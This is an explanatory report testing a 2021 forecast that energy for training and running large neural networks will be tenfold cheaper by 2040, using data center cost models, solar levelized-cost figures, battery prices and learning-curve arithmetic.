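# Will the cost of training and running large neural networks fall tenfold by 2040?

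## The 2021 forecast and the four costs it could mean

Large neural networks are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies build them by having specialized chips do an enormous amount of arithmetic, and the chips do more every time someone uses the finished model. The cost of chips, buildings and electricity largely determines how big a model a company can afford to build and how cheaply it can offer that model to the public.

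In 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo posted a list of things he thought would probably be true by 2040 and invited readers to object. The first was that energy would be ten times cheaper, at least for training and running giant neural networks, because solar power would keep getting cheaper (though more slowly than before) and better storage would smooth out the supply. He later added that fusion would probably contribute. He also expected the kind of computation neural networks need to be 100 times cheaper, with energy as the limiting factor. Energy would be the main cost of running the largest models, in huge data centers that would draw on vast solar farms and serve the world by day, when power is cheapest.

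Kokotajlo recalled that he reached the tenfold figure by extending the solar trend to 2040, which gave energy about 25 times cheaper, and then lowered that to be conservative. He wrote the list from memory one night and did not claim to be an expert on any of it.

### A future without a singularity

Kokotajlo made the whole list conditional on there being no singularity before 2040. A singularity here is a period in which AI takes over most research, including research on AI itself, and technology speeds up beyond what past trends can predict. He wanted to describe a business-as-usual future, one that a sensible person should at least have a plan for. He told one commenter that he did not expect the no-singularity assumption to hold, and about a year and a half later he wrote that it looked less and less likely. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the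 forecasting group he now leads, he moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Coding counts as fully automated once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

If he is right about that, energy prices in 2040 may not be a fair test of the energy forecast. Automated factories could make solar panels far cheaper than any trend implies, and AI systems could use so much electricity that its price rises, but neither outcome would show whether his 2021 prediction was sound.

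The condition also separates Kokotajlo from people who seem to agree with him. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), expects the cost of intelligence to end up near the cost of electricity because he thinks robots will make the chips and build the data centers, leaving little to pay for except power. Kokotajlo expected energy to become the main cost without any such upheaval, which is harder to bring about.

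One commenter raised another problem with the forecast's condition, arguing that without a singularity, investors would lose interest in giant models and AI would never use a dramatic amount of energy. So far, companies have spent heavily without one. According to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

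### The replies

A reader with the username jacopo thought a tenfold fall was too much and guessed two- to threefold, but called the guess uneducated and asked for an expert to correct it. Solar and wind power need metals, which jacopo expected to become scarce once these sources supplied most of the world's energy. Jacopo added that solar and wind also need land, which is scarce in India, China, Japan and Europe, and that people use more energy when it gets cheaper, which pushes the price back up. Another commenter argued more generally that a fall in the cost of supply is little help in predicting the price unless one knows how strongly buyers respond, since they may buy more until some new shortage stops them.

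Kokotajlo answered that solar power can grow almost without limit because there is plenty of empty, sunny land. A data center can sit beside the panels, so the power doesn't have to be sent to a city, and it can train models during the day if storage is a problem. Extra demand from AI would then mostly lead to more panels being built. It might even lower the price, since panels tend to get cheaper as factories make more of them.

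This deals with land better than with metals, because a panel in the desert needs as much metal as a panel anywhere else. jacopo argued that as manufacturing gets cheaper, raw materials become a larger share of a panel's cost, so at constant metal prices the decline must eventually slow. A tenfold fall would also go with perhaps five times the present energy supply, which jacopo reckoned would mean a hundredfold growth in wind and solar within 20 years. Others replied that people have predicted metal shortages for decades and have mostly been wrong. They cited a 1980 bet in which the economist Julian Simon wagered that five metals would get cheaper over the following decade. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet that they would not, and lost. jacopo accepted this record, and also conceded a point more useful to Kokotajlo, that power might become ten times cheaper at the solar farm but not at home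 if storage and distribution turned out to be the bottleneck.

A different reader had already pointed out that transmission made up 13% of the cost of electricity and local distribution 31%, by that reader's figures. Even if solar panels were free, 44% of the bill would remain. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.3, which is within the range jacopo reached by a different method. Kokotajlo agreed that this was a good point and became less confident about energy for uses other than AI. The forecast therefore depends heavily on data centers being built beside the solar panels. Such a site avoids most of the 44% but has to arrange its own power supply at night.

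Those who replied paid less attention to the claim that energy would be the main cost. Kokotajlo made a stronger version of this claim in a separate exchange, suggesting that within ten years or so hardware might be less than a tenth of the cost of training a giant model, with electricity, upkeep and rent making up most of the rest. Veedrac, in *All of Veedrac's Comments + Replies*, agreed that energy costs were already significant but doubted that hardware's share would fall that far this decade. The chip industry's roadmap for shrinking transistors, which ran to about 2028, implied that power use per unit of chip area would not rise by too much. Kokotajlo deferred to this with some regret, because he had hoped that electricity would limit how far the price of computation could fall.

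### Training, inference and the units

Training builds a model from data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both consist of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) estimates that training a recent frontier model (one of the most advanced of its day) takes around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one operation a second, that would take about 400 million years.

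A chatbot's reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one training run uses about as much compute as a trillion replies. ChatGPT has around a billion weekly users. If each received 20 replies a week, that would be about a trillion replies in a year, so neither training nor inference is small enough to ignore.

A kilowatt measures how fast a device draws energy, and a kilowatt-hour measures how much energy it has drawn. A one-kilowatt heater uses one kilowatt-hour in an hour. The largest data centers draw gigawatts, or millions of kilowatts. Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message on a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, or 0.0006 kilowatt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. Epoch AI's cost model of a large American data center assumes an electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a dollar buys enough electricity for about 20,000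 such replies. AI agents that write software use substantially more energy because they read longer inputs, do more intermediate reasoning and produce longer outputs.

### Four costs

"Ten times cheaper" can refer to at least four quantities, and Kokotajlo's list and replies contain a prediction about each.

| Cost | What it counts | Kokotajlo's expectation for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity price | Dollars per kilowatt-hour, as the data center pays it | Ten times lower |
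| Cost per computation | Dollars per FLOP, counting chips, buildings, electricity and upkeep | 100 times lower |
| Cost at fixed ability | What it costs to do a given task, with whichever model is cheapest at the time | Models the size of GPT-3, but better, cheap enough to run for free |
| Frontier bill | Total spending on training or running the most advanced models | At least a billion dollars for a training run |

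A household's driving shows how these costs can move in different directions. Suppose the price of gasoline rises by 20%. In the same year, the family buys a cheaper, more fuel-efficient car, and the total cost of driving a mile falls from 60 cents to 50. A new bridge shortens the drive to work from 20 miles to 10, so the cost of that trip falls from $12 to $5. With driving now cheaper, the family drives 3,000 miles on its summer holiday, its most ambitious trip, instead of 500, and the cost of the holiday's driving rises from $300 to $1,500.

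Ostrovsky finds that the average American electricity price, adjusted for inflation, has stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s. But in *Three Observations* (2025), Altman estimates that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and he adds that lower prices lead to much more use. AI's total energy use keeps climbing because bigger models and growing demand have outweighed the savings.

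Kokotajlo expected much the same split. He predicted that by 2040 someone would have trained a model with 100,000 times the computation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Cheaper computation would supply a factor of 100, and bigger budgets would have to supply the other 1,000. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the frontier models of the mid-2020s, at around 10²⁶, are already about halfway there in orders of magnitude.

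His prediction about running the largest models is harder to reconcile with the rest of his forecast. He expected them to be 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 but only a bit more expensive to run than GPT-3 was in 2021. If a model uses all its parameters for every word, a model 1,000 times larger needs about 1,000 times the computation. Even if each computation became 100 times cheaper, the larger model would still cost about ten times as much to run, and better model designs would have to eliminate most of that increase.

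### How the costs fit together

A simple identity connects the four:

cost of a task = computations needed × (hardware cost per computation + electricity per computation × delivered price)

In symbols, C = N × (h + e × p). N is the number of FLOP the task takes. The hardware cost h, in dollars per FLOP, is everything the owner pays, including buildings and upkeep but not electricity, divided by the total FLOP the equipment performs. The electricity used per computation, e, is in kilowatt-hours per FLOP and includes cooling. The delivered price of electricity, p, is in dollars per kilowatt-hour and includes transmission and other charges.

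The price of electricity is p, and the cost per computation is everything inside the parentheses. C is the cost at fixed ability if the task stays the same and N is the least computation that any current model needs for it. C is the frontier bill if N is the amount of computation the leading companies choose to use for their newest models, which keeps increasing. Solar and battery makers can lower p, chip designers work on h and e, and better algorithms reduce N.

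The identity also shows that parts of the forecast are hard to reconcile. The inputs to Epoch AI's model imply that electricity makes up about 7% of the yearly cost of owning and running an AI data center. If the cost per computation falls 100-fold from that starting point and electricity ends up as more than half of what remains, hardware cost per computation must fall at least 186-fold. Electricity cost per computation can fall only 7- to 14-fold, and a tenfold drop in the price of power would account for nearly all of that. The chips of 2040 would therefore have to be almost 200 times cheaper per computation but hardly any more energy-efficient. If electricity started at 20% of the cost, chips could become two to four times as efficient. Still, any large gain in efficiency would make energy less likely to become the main cost, even as it made AI cheaper.

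### The pace required

To fall by a factor of f over n years, a cost has to fall by a fraction 1 − f^(−1/n) each year. Here n is 19 for Kokotajlo's horizon, from 2021 to 2040, and 14 if we count from 2026.

| Total fall by 2040 | Yearly fall from 2021 | Yearly fall from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (jacopo's low guess) | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| 3 times (jacopo's high guess) | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 10 times (Kokotajlo, energy) | 11.4% | 15.2% |
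| 100 times (Kokotajlo, computation) | 21.5% | 28.0% |

A price that falls 11.4% a year halves about every 5.7 years, and one that falls 15.2% a year halves about every 4.2 years. The faster rate is needed for a tenfold fall from 2026 prices by 2040. It is also needed to meet the original forecast for any price that has not changed since 2021, because the whole fall must then happen in the remaining 14 years.

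Kokotajlo did not specify whether he meant prices before or after adjusting for inflation. With inflation at 2.5% a year, prices rise about 1.6-fold in 19 years, so electricity that had become ten times cheaper in real terms would be only about 6.3 times cheaper on the bill. A forecast about technology is most naturally read in real terms, so "tenfold" here means tenfold in constant dollars.

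## What an AI data center spends its money on

The effect of cheaper electricity on the cost of a computation depends on electricity's share of a data center's total costs. Epoch AI estimates that a typical site belonging to one of the big American cloud companies costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. The estimate is for a site whose computing equipment could draw 1 gigawatt at full power and consists entirely of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, cabinets that each hold 72 AI chips.

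### The bill, line by line

Servers and the network that links them cost far more than anything else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts their typical price at $30 billion per gigawatt of server power. Epoch AI calculates this by dividing a gigawatt by the power one rack draws, then multiplying by the price of a rack and its networking. Everything else the owner must buy or build before opening the site costs another $14 billion per gigawatt. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, finds much the same split for a campus that draws 200 megawatts in total: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the facility and $0.4 billion for extra power infrastructure.

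Within a rack, the AI chips are the biggest expense. Eastmoney's *海外研选* (2026) gives an October estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that a rack of Vera Rubin, the Nvidia system that follows the GB200, costs about $7.5 million. The 72 AI chips account for $4 million of that, memory and storage for $1.8 million, and networking for $1.2 million.

The next expense is the building. Older racks drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, but an AI rack can draw well over 100, and removing that much heat increasingly requires liquid cooling. Epoch AI adds 7–10% to ordinary construction costs to account for this. The site also needs substations to lower the voltage of grid power to a usable level, and fiber-optic cable to connect it to other data centers. For a Vera Rubin site that draws 1 gigawatt in total, Bernstein estimates that everything outside the racks costs $12.7 billion, made up of $4.5 billion for land and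 buildings, $3.2 billion for electrical equipment, $1.8 billion for cooling and $3.2 billion for other machinery.

The running costs are electricity, upkeep, wages, taxes and water. Epoch AI includes property and payroll taxes but no sales tax on the equipment, because most states exempt data centers from it. Land doesn't wear out, so Epoch AI counts only the return that the company could have earned by investing the land's purchase price elsewhere.

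### From purchase price to yearly cost

We can't directly compare a $30 billion purchase with a yearly electricity bill. The owner has to earn back the price of the servers before they wear out or become obsolete, along with a return for the investors and lenders who put up the money. Epoch AI therefore multiplies each purchase by a capital recovery factor, using the same formula that sets the payments on a mortgage:

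yearly cost = purchase price × r / (1 − (1 + r)^(−n))

Here n is the equipment's lifespan in years and r is the discount rate, the yearly return that investors and lenders require. For r, Epoch AI uses the average cost of capital in the computer services industry. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year and $1 billion of buildings costs $130 million.

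At a discount rate of 9%, for example, those factors would correspond to lifespans of about five and a half years for servers and 14 years for buildings. The owner of $1 billion of servers would pay about $1.3 billion over their lifespan, including $0.3 billion in financing costs.

Servers don't last as long as buildings, so they make up a larger share of the yearly cost than of the purchase price. With the Hub's figures, computing equipment accounts for 68% of upfront spending but 80% of the yearly capital cost ($7.2 billion out of $9.0 billion). Epoch AI's cost model has a lower yearly total, $8.5 billion, even though it also includes running costs, so the two estimates must use somewhat different prices. Electricity's share would be similar either way, at about 6% with the Hub's capital costs and 7% in Epoch AI's model.

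### The energy share

The 7% takes only a few steps to derive. Cooling and power conversion use electricity too, and Epoch AI allows for them with a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.14. This is the site's total electricity use divided by the use of its computing equipment. The equipment doesn't run at full power all year either, so Epoch AI assumes that average use is 71% of the maximum. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, the site therefore uses:

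1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ 7.1 billion kWh

At 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs about $0.59 billion, or 7% of the site's yearly cost of $8.5 billion. Each 1-cent change in the price per kilowatt-hour ($10 per megawatt-hour) raises or lowers the yearly cost by $71 million, or about 0.8%.

A general formula gives the effect of larger changes. If an input makes up a share s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, its cost falls from s to s/k, and the total falls by

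s(1 − 1/k)

If electricity makes up 7% of a data center's yearly cost, cutting the electricity bill tenfold would reduce the total by about 6%. A site that costs $8.5 billion a year would then cost just under $8 billion. Free electricity would save 7%.

So even if Kokotajlo is right about the price of electricity, AI computation would be only about 6% cheaper as a direct result. By the same formula, the two- or threefold drop in electricity prices that jacopo expected would save between 3% and 5%. Their forecasts therefore differ by less than three percentage points of the cost of running a data center.

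Electricity would be the main cost, as Kokotajlo expected, only if costs changed a great deal. If other costs stayed the same, electricity would need to cost about $1.12 per kilowatt-hour, more than 13 times what Epoch AI assumes, to make up half of the total. Alternatively, everything else would need to become about 13 times cheaper while the electricity bill stayed the same.

### What makes the share larger or smaller

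Epoch AI's site is a stylized average. Real data centers pay different prices for power and keep their chips for different lengths of time, so the table varies both assumptions. The totals for equipment kept for three or seven years come from Epoch AI, and the other rows follow from the arithmetic above.

| Assumption | Electricity, per year | Total, per year | Energy share | Saving if electricity is ten times cheaper |
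|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's standard case | $0.59 billion | $8.5 billion | 7.0% | 6.3% |
| Computing equipment lasts 3 years | $0.59 billion | $13 billion | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| Computing equipment lasts 7 years | $0.59 billion | $7 billion | 8.4% | 7.6% |
| Equipment always runs at full power | $0.83 billion | $8.7 billion | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Electricity costs 4 cents per kWh | $0.28 billion | $8.2 billion | 3.5% | 3.1% |
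| Electricity costs 15 cents per kWh | $1.06 billion | $9.0 billion | 11.9% | 10.7% |
| 7 years and 15 cents | $1.06 billion | $7.5 billion | 14.2% | 12.8% |
| Everything except electricity costs half as much | $0.59 billion | $4.5 billion | 13.0% | 11.7% |

The lifespan of the chips matters more to the owner than the price of electricity. Keeping the equipment for seven years saves $1.5 billion a year compared with the standard case, nearly three times the saving from a 90% cut in the electricity price. Nobody knows yet how long today's AI chips will stay useful, and companies assume different lifespans in their accounts. According to Bernstein, Google writes off its servers over six years, Amazon over five and Meta over four to five, while Microsoft uses two to six years for its computing equipment.

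Cheaper chips raise energy's share of spending only if they cost less per watt. Bernstein estimates that a system built around Google's AI chip, the TPU v7, costs less than 40% as much as a Vera Rubin rack. But it also draws only about 80 kilowatts, compared with 220, so a gigawatt site needs 9,783 of these systems instead of 3,557 racks. The two sites cost almost the same, at $39.0 billion and $39.5 billion, and electricity makes up about the same share of spending at both. If computing equipment cost half as much per watt, the Hub's figures imply that energy's share would rise from 6% to about 10%.

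A company can't recover the price of chips it has already bought by switching them off, so it is better off running them as long as they earn more than their electricity and upkeep cost. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) puts the electricity for an H100, an older Nvidia chip, at about $1,000 a year, while the chip rents for roughly $2 an hour, or more than $15,000 a year. Electricity would have to become at least 15 times more expensive to use up all the rent, which is why Epoch AI thinks existing data centers would keep running through a severe energy shock. Planned data centers are more vulnerable, since a 10–20% rise in total costs could lead companies to cancel some of them.

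Cheap electricity could also lower the cost of AI by keeping chips in use longer. An owner retires a chip when competition from newer models pushes its rent below its running costs, and cheaper power would delay that. The extra years wouldn't be worth much, though. By then an H100 would rent for about $1,000 a year, roughly what it would cost to run without the cheaper power. Cutting its electricity bill to $100 would let the owner keep up to $900 a year from a chip that once brought in more than $15,000.

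### Other estimates

Rents also provide a check on Epoch AI's 7%, because they are what customers actually pay rather than a modeled estimate of a site's costs. At the prices above, electricity is 6% or 7% of an H100's rent. Rent includes any profit the owner makes, so electricity's share of the owner's costs could be a little higher.

Electricity seems to be a much larger share of the cost in figures from Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer that assembles many of Nvidia's servers. Mujtaba reports in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* that Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said a 1-gigawatt Vera Rubin site costs up to $47 billion to build and uses $1.3 billion of electricity a year. Depreciation, the yearly loss in the equipment's value, is six times the electricity bill. If those were the only two costs, electricity would be 14% of the total.

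Liu's figures match a Bernstein research note of June 8, 2026, down to the 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, so they probably shouldn't count as a separate estimate. 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* lists the note's assumptions, which explain why the share is so high. Bernstein used an electricity price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which it described as on the high side. At that price, a one-gigawatt site that draws full power every hour of the year has an electricity bill of $1.3 billion. Bernstein also spread the purchase price evenly over six years and included no return for investors.

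At Epoch AI's power price and utilization, the same site's electricity bill drops to about $0.52 billion a year. With Epoch AI's capital recovery factors, the $32.3 billion of racks and $15 billion of other construction cost $9.7 billion a year, so electricity is 5% of the total. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement comes from assumptions about power prices, running hours and financing. The 14% figure could still be about right for a site that pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and keeps its chips busy around the clock.

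In October, Bernstein cut its estimate for a Vera Rubin rack from $9.1 million to $7.5 million, mainly because it now expected the rack to contain less storage and its fastest memory to be cheaper. That lowered the estimated cost of the site to $39.5 billion and yearly depreciation to $6.6 billion, while the electricity bill stayed at $1.3 billion. Electricity's share rose from 14% to between 16% and 17% without any change in the price of power.

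*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100-megawatt site and estimates that electricity takes less than 5% of revenue in the standard American case and generally below 10%. Electricity's share of cost would be higher, because revenue includes profit. Doubling the price of electricity reduces the site's lifetime value, roughly $10 billion, by $441 million. The model uses Epoch AI's hardware costs, so it isn't a fully independent check. But the paper also cites the investment firm New Street Research, which assumed more expensive power and still found that depreciation of chips and servers was about seven times the cost of electricity.

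GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares the cost of a 100-megawatt site in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Total costs are similar, even though energy is more expensive in the Emirates. Epoch AI built its own model on this work.

Training runs show much the same pattern as whole data centers. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 million kilowatt-hours to train its model Grok 4 and that the run cost $490 million. xAI appears to have powered the site mostly with mobile gas turbines, and Epoch AI allowed for an electricity price between 8 and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. At those prices, the power would have cost between $25 million and $62 million, or 5–13% of the total.

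Costs were divided similarly for older models. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by training computation when they came out. They estimated hardware cost from the value the chips lost during each training run, assuming that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year as better ones appear. They calculated electricity cost from the chips' rated power, the fraction of it they typically draw, the overhead for cooling and that year's electricity price. AI chips made up 44% of the combined cost of hardware and energy on average, the rest of the servers 29% and the network between servers 17%, which leaves about a tenth for energy.

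For four of the models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues also counted the cost of experiments, failed attempts and research staff. Staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing the model and energy for only 2–6%, an even smaller share than energy has of computing costs alone.

Some sources give energy a larger role. Rabobank's *The sprint* puts power at 10–15% of a data center's total cost of ownership. Higher power prices may explain part of the difference. Rabobank estimates that power from a site's own generators costs $100 to $165 per megawatt-hour, and using those prices in Epoch AI's model gives an energy share of 8–13%. McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* finds that electricity prices help explain why costs differ between countries, but it leaves out chips and servers because it covers landlords whose tenants supply their own. Excluding computing equipment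 from the Hub's figures makes electricity about a quarter of the remaining cost. Cheap solar power could therefore matter a good deal to a company that only rents out powered buildings, but it would hardly change the cost of the computation done inside them.

### Cheap energy and the price of chips

All of these estimates treat the price of chips as fixed, but factories need electricity to make chips. If energy became ten times cheaper everywhere, the chips should become cheaper too, and the saving would be larger than 6%.

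Chip factories use a lot of electricity. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, used 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, about 8% of Taiwan's total. Epoch AI calculates that this cost about $3 billion at the average Taiwanese industrial price of around 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. That was less than 3% of TSMC's revenue.

The effect on the price of a finished chip is smaller still, because Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it pays to have it made. In Epoch AI's illustration, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000. If electricity makes up 3% of that $10,000, it adds $300 per chip, or less than 1% of the selling price. Power at a tenth of the cost would save $270. Even if Nvidia and TSMC passed on all of that, the total saving for a data center would increase by only about half a percentage point.

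TSMC's bill doesn't include the energy that other companies use to purify silicon, make memory, smelt copper or produce cement, so energy's true share of costs must be higher. Suppose that energy of all kinds made up 10% of the cost of everything a data center buys apart from electricity, several times TSMC's own share. If all of that energy became ten times cheaper along with the site's electricity, and every supplier passed on the full saving, the data center's costs would fall by about 15%. A solar boom in the American desert wouldn't be enough to achieve this, because most of the chips come from Taiwan and much of the memory from South Korea, places that both get 30–40% of their electricity from natural gas.

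## How fast solar panels and batteries are getting cheaper

Kokotajlo started from the trend in solar costs. The investment bank Lazard estimates each year what electricity from a large new American solar plant costs. Its average fell tenfold in 12 years, from $359 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in 2009 to $36 per MWh, or 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, in 2021. But by July 2026 the average had risen to $69, according to Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026). Lazard doesn't adjust these averages for inflation, which probably accounts for about a quarter of the increase.

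The worldwide cost of solar power has leveled off. *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), puts the average cost of electricity from new solar plants at $408 per MWh in 2010, $54 in 2021 and $44 in 2025, all in constant dollars. The cost fell by almost 17% a year up to 2021 and by 5% a year from then to 2025, but it did not fall after 2023. For solar power to be ten times cheaper in 2040 than in 2021, its cost would now have to fall 13% a year for 15 years.

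### What the levelized cost measures

The owner of a solar plant spends nearly all the money before the plant delivers anything, then sells electricity for decades. The levelized cost of electricity (LCOE) turns this into a single price, the plant's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it delivers, with future years discounted:

LCOE = Σ [Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ] / Σ [Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ]

Cₜ is what the owner spends in year t, Eₜ is the electricity delivered that year, and r is the discount rate. An owner who sold every megawatt-hour at this price would recover all costs and earn exactly the required return. If output and upkeep are the same every year, the formula reduces to one that uses the capital recovery factor from the data center calculation:

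LCOE = (construction cost × capital recovery factor + yearly upkeep) / yearly output

The cheapest plant in Lazard's range has a capacity of 200 megawatts and costs $1,250 per kilowatt to build, or $250 million. Upkeep costs $8.25 per kilowatt a year, or $1.65 million. The plant delivers 525,600 MWh a year, which is 30% of what it would deliver if it ran at full power day and night (its capacity factor). Lazard assumes the plant lasts 35 years and its owner borrows 60% of the money at 8% and needs a 12% return on the rest. After tax, this works out to a discount rate of 7.7% and a capital recovery factor of about 0.083.

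($250 million × 0.083 + $1.65 million) / 525,600 MWh ≈ $43 per MWh

Lazard's own result is $40, because its model also follows taxes and depreciation year by year.

Financing accounts for most of the $43. If the owner could finance the plant at 0%, its electricity would cost about $17 per MWh. Lazard finds that the average cost of electricity from American solar plants rises from $53 to $83 per MWh as the after-tax cost of capital goes from 4.2% to 10%, with the same panels in the same places.

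Upkeep is only about $3 of the $43, but it would make a tenfold fall, to $4.30, harder to reach. If upkeep still took $3.10, the remaining $1.20 would cover a plant costing $36 per kilowatt, about one thirty-fifth of $1,250. Dardour and colleagues find that upkeep costs also fell between 2010 and 2025, but by 55%, compared with 88% for construction costs.

### Where costs have stalled or risen

IRENA calculates its averages from a database of individual projects, giving larger plants more weight. China built over 60% of the solar capacity added worldwide in 2025, so it strongly affects the average. Outside China, electricity from the average new plant cost $55 per MWh, compared with $44 worldwide.

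| Country | Construction cost in 2025, per kW | Change from 2024 | Levelized cost in 2025, per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $545 | +2% | $35 |
| China | $533 | −12% | $36 |
| Brazil | $672 | −10% | $37 |
| United States | $1,180 | +9% | $62 |
| Germany | $850 | +40% | $65 |

In China, electricity from new solar plants became 7% more expensive even though the plants became 12% cheaper to build. The government had replaced guaranteed prices for solar power with market prices, which made the owners' income less certain and financing more expensive. New plants also had a lower capacity factor, 15.6% compared with 17.3% a year earlier.

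Chinese industrial policy may also slow the fall in the price of panels. Manufacturers built so many factories that panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, often to near or below the cost of production. Part of that fall therefore came from lower profits, and manufacturers can't keep cutting prices that way. The government is now pushing the industry to consolidate, and in April 2026 it ended a tax rebate on exports of some solar products. Panel prices in Europe had already risen by 5–14% in the first quarter.

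Dardour and colleagues blame import tariffs and supply problems for the rise in U.S. construction costs. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) tracks American costs using data from 425 projects. It combines each plant's actual construction cost and output with industry averages for upkeep, lifespan and financing. It puts the levelized cost of plants that opened in 2024 at $60 per MWh, up 25% since 2022. The latest increase came from more expensive financing, higher construction costs and slightly lower output.

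Federal tax credits cut the owner's cost from $60 to $41, so losing them would raise it by almost half. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 phases out the credits for solar. According to *Solar Industry Research Data*, from the American solar trade association SEIA, developers secured them for more than 200 gigawatts of projects before a deadline in July 2026, about six times what the country added in 2025.

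The sources seem to disagree about what has happened in the United States since then, mostly because they treat financing differently. PV Tech's *IRENA* reports that the levelized cost jumped from $59 to $70 in 2024. Dardour and colleagues find that it then fell 11% in 2025, which they attribute to cheaper financing that outweighed a 9% rise in construction costs. Lazard's average rose 18% between its 2025 and 2026 editions. Lazard assumes the same interest rate and return every year, so its average reflects the higher construction costs but not the cheaper financing. Lazard also takes the midpoint between its cheapest and most expensive plants instead of weighting real projects by size, so I would trust the direction of its average more than the exact level.

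### What the money buys

Cheaper panels used to make solar plants much cheaper. They now have less effect because panels are no longer most of the cost. Across the 30 or so countries for which Dardour and colleagues give a breakdown, construction costs in 2025 divided on average as follows:

| Part of the plant | Share of construction cost |
|---|---|
| Modules, and inverters to convert their output for the grid | 35% |
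| Other equipment, such as mounts, cables and the grid connection | 27% |
| Labor for installation and inspection | 18% |
| Design, permits, financing during construction and the developer's margin | 18% |

The plant would cost about 32% less if modules and inverters became ten times cheaper and nothing else changed, and 35% less if they were free.

During the Chinese price war, module prices fell by about two-thirds from 2022 to 2024, while the average construction cost of solar plants fell 26%, from $954 to $708 per kilowatt, and the levelized cost of their electricity fell 14%, from $50 to $43 per MWh. In Germany in 2025, plants became more expensive to build even though modules got cheaper, because the cost of other equipment and labor rose by more than module prices fell.

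The average solar plant cost $667 per kilowatt in 2025, so a tenfold fall would bring the cost to about $67. The entire plant, including its steel, wiring, labor and permits, would then cost less than the cheapest category of panels alone sold for in Europe in early 2026, which was about $70 per kilowatt.

### Batteries

Battery prices have continued to fall quickly, at least outside the United States. They are also given in dollars per kilowatt-hour, but here that means the price of the capacity to store one kilowatt-hour, which the buyer pays for once and can use thousands of times.

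BloombergNEF's yearly survey of battery prices for vehicles and grid storage, *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), found that the average pack was 8% cheaper than in 2024. The average price had fallen 20% the year before, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025). ESS News' *BNEF* reports that the average price of packs for stationary storage fell 45% in one year, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. BloombergNEF attributes the decline to too many factories, fierce competition and a switch to cheaper lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells, much like the familiar explanation for falling solar prices. It expected the overall average to fall only 3% in 2026, as reported in EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025).

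A storage plant needs power electronics, cables and installation as well as batteries. Dardour and colleagues estimate that a complete system that can deliver full power for four hours cost $140 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, almost 30% less than in 2024 and 95% less than in 2010. In China the figure was below $70. Battery modules make up more than half of the total, so cheaper batteries still considerably reduce the cost of a storage plant.

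Lazard puts the cost of a four-hour battery system in the United States at $270 to $365 per kilowatt-hour, four to five times the Chinese price. Its estimate of the levelized cost of storage, which includes buying the electricity to charge the battery, rose from $115–254 per MWh in 2025 to $210–292 in 2026. Lazard attributes the rise to tariffs on imported batteries, which cut American developers off from cheap Chinese cells. New rules also restrict tax credits for projects with ties to certain foreign countries, and suppliers have begun moving production to Southeast Asia and the United States. Because the technology isn't the cause, a change of policy could reverse much of this, but for now a solar-powered data center in Texas can't buy storage at close to the Chinese price.

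### Learning curves

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Many other products have since followed the same pattern, known as Wright's law or the learning curve:

cost now = starting cost × (cumulative output now / cumulative output at the start)^(−b)

The exponent b sets how quickly the cost falls, and the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). With a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32, and the cost falls by 20% each time the total amount ever produced doubles.

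Studies of solar modules since the 1970s usually find a learning rate of 20–25%, meaning that the price falls by that much each time cumulative production doubles. For lithium-ion cells, Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik found a rate of about 20%, and BloombergNEF has used about 18% for complete packs.

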